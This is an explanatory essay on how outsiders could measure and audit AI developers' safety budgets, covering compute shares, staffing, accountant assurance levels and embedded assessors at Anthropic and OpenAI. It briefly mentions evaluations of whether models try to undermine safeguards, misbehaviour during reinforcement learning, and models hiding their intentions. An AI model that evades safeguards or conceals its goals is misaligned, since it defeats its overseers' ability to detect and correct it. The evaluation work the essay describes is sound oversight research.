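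In 2024, Oscar Delaney, Oliver Guest and Zoe Williams looked only at safety papers from the same three companies. They found 80 from January 2022 to July 2024 and sorted them into nine approaches. Counting papers by approach is a good way to find neglected topics, but it gives a short paper by two people the same weight as a year-long project that used twenty people and thousands of chips.

The number of safety staff can serve as a rough proxy for a safety budget. In a Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) roughly estimated that 373 of more than 11,000 employees at four AI companies, or 3.4%, worked full-time on safety. About 200 were at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. An estimate like this easily misses people who spend only part of their time on safety. It also wouldn't have revealed that OpenAI's Superalignment team was short of chips rather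 than people.

In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of the compute it used for AI research and development from July 13 to 20, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). It published this figure outside its financial accounts. The share is less than a fifth of the one-third that Bengio, Hinton and colleagues proposed, though their target applied to whole research budgets.

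Anthropic's 6% figure is probably more useful than any of the outside estimates, because Anthropic can see its own computing jobs. But it covers only one week, which Anthropic chose. If a large training run had started that week, the safety share would have fallen even if the safety teams had carried on as before.

Anthropic seems to intend the figure as a start. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the public should be able to follow how compute is allocated, how much AI research AI systems do themselves, and how well people oversee AI agents. The company also plans to have outside evaluators monitor these measurements.

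### What the two main indexes ask

Two well-known indexes grade AI developers on safety or openness, but neither appears to score how much they spend on safety.

The Future of Life Institute grades AI companies in its AI Safety Index. For the July 2026 edition, seven reviewers used mostly public documents to score 37 indicators, and Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+, Axios reported. The institute also surveys the companies, and the survey would be a natural place to ask about budgets. In an earlier survey, it asked whether companies had commissioned outside tests before releasing a model (Future of Life Institute, 2025). OpenAI named two government institutes and three private testing groups, which outsiders could ask for confirmation. A figure for safety spending would be much harder to confirm. Four companies, including xAI, didn't answer the 2026 survey.

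Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores what companies disclose about how they build their models. Its indicators have included the compute and energy used in training, which would help an outsider work out a developer's total spending but not the share that goes to safety. The scoring is strict on vague answers. In Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, OpenAI got no points for saying that its training data came from public information, partners, users, and its own trainers and researchers. If Stanford scored safety spending the same way, a developer would get no points for saying that it invests heavily in safety.

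### A report that outsiders could check

A useful safety report would give one set of figures for safety research alone (the narrow definition) and another for everything that makes models safer (the broad one). It would list money, staff and compute separately and compare each with the company's plan. A company that changed a definition would recalculate the previous year's figures.

Here is such a report for an invented developer. It measures compute in millions of H100-hours. One H100-hour is the work an Nvidia H100 chip does in an hour. Newer chips do more work per hour, so an hour on one of them counts as more than one H100-hour.

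| | 2026, as first reported | 2026, restated | 2027 plan | 2027 actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Narrow definition** | | | | |
| Money, without compute | $150m | $150m | $200m | $210m |
| Staff, as full-time equivalents | 150 | 150 | 200 | 200 |
| Compute received | 40 | 40 | 80 | 30 |
| Compute received in the last quarter | 10 | 10 | 20 | 18 |
| Compute that safety teams requested | 50 | 50 | – | 90 |
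| **Broad definition** | | | | |
| Money, without compute | $1.2b | $1.7b | $1.9b | $1.8b |
| **Whole company** | | | | |
| Research compute | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |

In 2027 this developer hired everyone it had promised to hire and spent slightly more money than planned, but it gave its safety researchers 62.5% less compute than planned. A single total in dollars would make the shortfall look much smaller. With compute valued at $2 per H100-hour, the planned total was $360 million and the actual total was $270 million, only 25% less.

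The last row shows that the company's research compute doubled, so safety's share of it fell from 4% to 1.5%. The company could still truthfully advertise 30 million hours of safety research.

The restated column shows how much of the increase in broad spending came from the company counting more activities as safety. On the new definition, spending rose by about 6%, from $1.7 billion in 2026 to $1.8 billion. Without the restated column, it would seem to have risen by 50%, from $1.2 billion.

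The safety teams received 18 million of their 30 million hours in the last quarter, which suggests that managers noticed the shortfall late and tried to make up for it. Researchers can't always make good use of so many chips at short notice. The teams had also asked for 90 million hours, three times what they got. The panel that reviewed BP's refineries never saw a figure like this. Teams might exaggerate their requests if they knew the company would publish them, so the row for requested hours is weaker evidence than the others.

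Readers cannot detect a false entry from the report alone, however it is laid out. A developer could label experiments for a coding product as safety research and still produce a report that looks excellent, so someone has to check the underlying records.

### Checking compute

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives a detailed method for checking how a company divides its compute. The method is meant to verify that a company has slowed its work on more capable models, but anyone checking a safety budget would need most of the same records.

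Under one proposal, a company would log every computing job. For a research job, it would record who owns it, which chips it used and for how long, and which code and data were involved. The company would then convert all the hours into a common unit, because an hour on an old chip provides less computing than an hour on a new one. This conversion would have mattered for OpenAI's Superalignment team, which reportedly got mostly old chips.

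Next, AI systems and people classify the jobs. Dean and Larsen count a job as capabilities work if it makes models more capable at all, even if it also makes them safer. A company would therefore gain little by describing a dual-purpose project as safety research. In their invented example, capabilities research takes 64% of all compute and other research takes 4%.

The company publishes the results, perhaps every two weeks, and describes about 30 randomly chosen projects that it classified as non-capabilities research. A project that uses twice as much compute is twice as likely to be chosen. If a fraction m of the compute in that category is mislabelled, the chance that at least one of the 30 choices is a mislabelled project is roughly:

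1 − (1 − m)³⁰

A single sample has about a 96% chance of including mislabelled compute if a tenth of the compute is mislabelled, but only a 45% chance if a fiftieth is. Over a year of fortnightly samples, even the smaller amount would almost certainly appear in at least one. Someone would still have to recognize the mislabelling from the description, which a company could write misleadingly.

Dean and Larsen estimate that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even against a company trying hard to cheat. If they mean 6% of all compute, the possible error is larger than the 4% allocated to non-capabilities research in their example. A check precise enough to confirm a slowdown may therefore be too imprecise to confirm a small safety budget.

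A company could also leave jobs out of the log or run them on someone else's computers. An accountant could look for missing jobs by comparing the logged total with the chips the company owns and with invoices from its cloud suppliers. Those invoices are good evidence because other companies write them.

A related problem arises with laws that apply only to models whose cost or compute exceeds a threshold, because a developer can gain by counting selectively. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025), by Stephen Casper, Luke Bailey and Tim Schreier, proposes seven principles that would make this harder without discouraging companies from reducing risks. Those two aims are in tension, because leaving safety work out of the total lets companies do more of it without crossing the threshold but also gives them a reason to label other work as safety.

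### Checking people, and how sure the accountant is

An accountant could check the staff figure by matching safety team lists with payroll records. The accountant should use an average over the year, since a company could move 50 engineers to a safety team on December 30 and move them back in January. People who divide their time are harder to count. Six hundred employees who each spend a third of their time on safety amount to 200 full-time equivalents, but only if that fraction is accurate. Computing logs and samples of the employees' work would help test the estimate.

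Accountants should also report salaries separately from pay in shares. When a company's valuation rises, the same grant of shares is worth more, so safety spending could appear to rise even if the company hired nobody.

How much an outsider can rely on the result depends on what the company hires the accountant to do:

| Type of work | What the accountant does | What the report concludes |
|---|---|---|
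| Agreed procedures | Carries out a set list of tests | Gives the results of each test, with no overall opinion |
| Limited assurance | Mostly questions staff and looks for unusual figures | The accountant found nothing to suggest that the figure is materially wrong |
| Reasonable assurance | Tests the records in depth, as in an audit | The figure is fairly stated in all material respects |

Agreed procedures are probably the best place to start, because an accountant can carry them out before anyone has settled what counts as safety spending. For example, the accountant might trace 50 jobs labelled as safety research to their owners and report that 46 matched their descriptions, two belonged to a product team, and two had no clear owner. Readers could then judge how serious those findings were.

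The other two types need a written definition for the accountant to check the figure against. They also need a threshold for material errors based on the safety budget rather than the company's revenue. If the threshold were 5% of the reported safety compute, an error of 1.5 million hours would be material for the developer in the table.

### Auditors who understand AI

An accountant may be able to confirm that a computing job ran and who paid for it, but not whether it was safety research. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes specialist auditors who would see confidential records, including compute allocation, and interview staff. Miles Brundage, the lead author, used to run OpenAI's AGI Readiness team.

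Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels. The first reflects the best of current practice, and they recommend it as the baseline for advanced AI in general. At the second, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors get more confidential information, rely less on what the company tells them, and examine the company as a whole. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but neither of the top two levels is feasible yet.

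These levels measure confidence in a company's claims about safety and security, so they don't correspond exactly to limited and reasonable assurance. A proper check of a safety budget would probably need at least the second level, because an auditor at the first would depend too much on the company's own summary. Checking a budget might still be easier than many of the other checks, because auditors are used to working with payroll records and suppliers' invoices, whereas nobody has a reliable way to prove that a model isn't hiding its intentions.

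Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs, and they recommend a separate body to supervise auditors. Some of these researchers work for organizations that already assess AI companies, so they have an interest in a bigger market for audits. That conflict of interest is a reason to take their independence rules seriously and to apply the same rules to the researchers themselves.

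An auditor may not need to see a company's most sensitive records. *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a test of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite by AVERI, the institute where Brundage works. Both sides approved the software in advance. The encrypted questions and the model then went into a sealed part of Google's computers, so Google didn't see the questions and AVERI didn't see the model's inner workings.

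A similar arrangement could probably work for compute records. The auditor's program could read the job log inside the sealed system and release only the share of compute that went to safety, keeping the rest of the log secret. The auditor would still need invoices or another outside record to find jobs the company had left out of the log.

### Assessors inside the companies

Outside assessors have recently begun to work inside AI companies. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI, had staff at Anthropic for 11 weeks from August to October 2026 to study whether AI was speeding up the company's research. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed data on training compute and staffing. They were confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the recent acceleration. So an assessor can study a company's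 resources and publish a conclusion without publishing the data.

METR was also supposed to check how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that part midway, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary of METR's findings. The summary gives no reason. Anthropic may have run out of time or wanted METR to concentrate on its main question. Still, METR was working there when Anthropic published its 6% estimate and would have been the obvious group to check it.

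Anthropic also had the right to remove confidential information from METR's report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could disclose that this evidence had been removed and still publish its main conclusions, but readers have to rely heavily on METR's judgment.

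OpenAI announced its own programme on November 16, 2026. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organizations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. None of their announced tasks covers safety spending.

| Assessor | Main task at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine safeguards, and whether anyone would notice |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and probably a later test of its monitoring |
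| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Goodfire | Study of models' inner workings to help OpenAI monitor and correct training |

Sam Altman promised in September that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access". Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the group's access isn't comparable to that. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained that the tasks were narrow, that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

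In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the programme and the choice of assessors but concluded that it fell short of Altman's pledge. He thought Goodfire's role looked like contract work because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Under the terms, Transluce can ask for more access during its six weeks and will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It could request staffing and compute records to check whether OpenAI's testing team had enough of both to do its job. Even a public refusal would be more informative than OpenAI's usual silence.

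Employees' statements would be harder to use. Under the terms that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo Research can't publish information from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If a researcher said that her team had received a third of its promised compute, Apollo would need either access to the logs or OpenAI's confirmation to report the figure. Apollo could still tell readers that OpenAI had declined to confirm something, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits essential.

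Assessors also depend on the companies they assess. Transluce isn't taking payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI must approve its staff and decides how much they can see. Bot Mutiny reported that METR had acknowledged that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies. One member of METR's team at Anthropic had also declined a job offer from the company, so a colleague reviewed that person's work. These problems are manageable if assessors disclose them, as METR did, but an assessor hoping for another invitation may hesitate to ask about a budget the company doesn't want to discuss.

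### What employees can reveal

The public learned about the Superalignment team's compute shortage from people who had worked on or with the team. Employees notice when managers refuse their requests for compute, and they can explain whether a project was really about safety. But they usually see only part of the company and may exaggerate their own team's needs. Their accounts are most useful for helping an auditor decide what to check in the records.

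Staff also have to feel safe enough to talk. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on sensitive information. The three disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety, the Associated Press reported. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and he said that talking to METR was part of his job. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

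Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing the messages. A company needs rules against leaks, and some safety researchers know secrets that rivals or criminals would value. But even if OpenAI was justified, other employees may now be more careful around assessors. The three researchers wrote that they feared what the company said about their dismissal had already discouraged open disagreement about safety.

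A company could reduce this fear by writing down which records employees may show an assessor and letting employees talk to the assessor without a manager present. It could also let the assessor ask safety researchers, in an anonymous survey, whether they had received the compute they were promised. METR used employee surveys at Anthropic, so this would be a small change from existing practice.

### What if the money buys little?

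The main objection to checking a safety budget is that spending is only an input, so a developer could pass every check and still release a dangerous model. Critics might reasonably prefer that auditors examine the models instead.

METR's October 2026 review of an Anthropic risk report is a good example of that alternative. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined whether the evidence supported Anthropic's argument that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models weren't capable enough to cause such harm, rather than because of its safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

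METR had been more critical of another Anthropic argument, that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support it. No budget could have revealed either weakness. For someone worried about what a model might do this year, METR's reviews are much more useful than a table of staff and chips.

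But in the October review, Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review, although it made no redactions. The verdict also depended heavily on expert judgment, whereas two accountants using the same logs and the same definition should arrive at similar figures.

Budget figures would also help explain a reviewer's findings. METR thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. If the monitoring team had asked for twice as many people and been refused, Anthropic could fix the problem by spending more. If the team had everything it wanted, probably nobody knows how to do better yet, and a bigger budget might not help for years.

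Spending can also give an earlier warning. In METR's view, Anthropic's models were low-risk mostly because their abilities were limited, and METR later estimated that the company was improving those abilities about twice as fast as before. Its safeguards will therefore have to become much better. A fall in the safety share from 6% to 2% would be worrying even before tests of a finished model could show the effect. Research on controlling future models may have no finished result to test.

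### Relabelling, secrecy and cost

Companies would have much more reason to relabel work if a law or pledge set a target. A developer at 3% under the narrow definition could reach a target of 10% by moving product engineers into a team with "safety" in its name. Two definitions and random checks would make this harder, but some relabeling would probably go undetected. Researchers might also learn to describe ordinary projects as safety work to get more chips. Collecting figures for a year or two before anyone sets a target may be wise, since companies would have less to gain from inflating the figures during that time and auditors would learn what normal changes look like.

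A developer has good reason to keep the details private, but secrecy doesn't justify withholding the percentages. Anthropic evidently thought it could publish its 6% figure without revealing its total compute. The invented developer could publish that safety's share fell from 4% to 1.5% and show the hours only to its auditor.

The cost of checking a safety budget looks small for a large company. METR's work at Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people for 11 weeks. If a similar check cost $1 million, it would be about 0.01% of Anthropic's reported research and development expense for the first half of 2026. Anthropic's staff would also have to answer questions and prepare records, which would be much harder for a small developer.

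The largest developers probably have many of the records already, because they have to decide who gets scarce chips.
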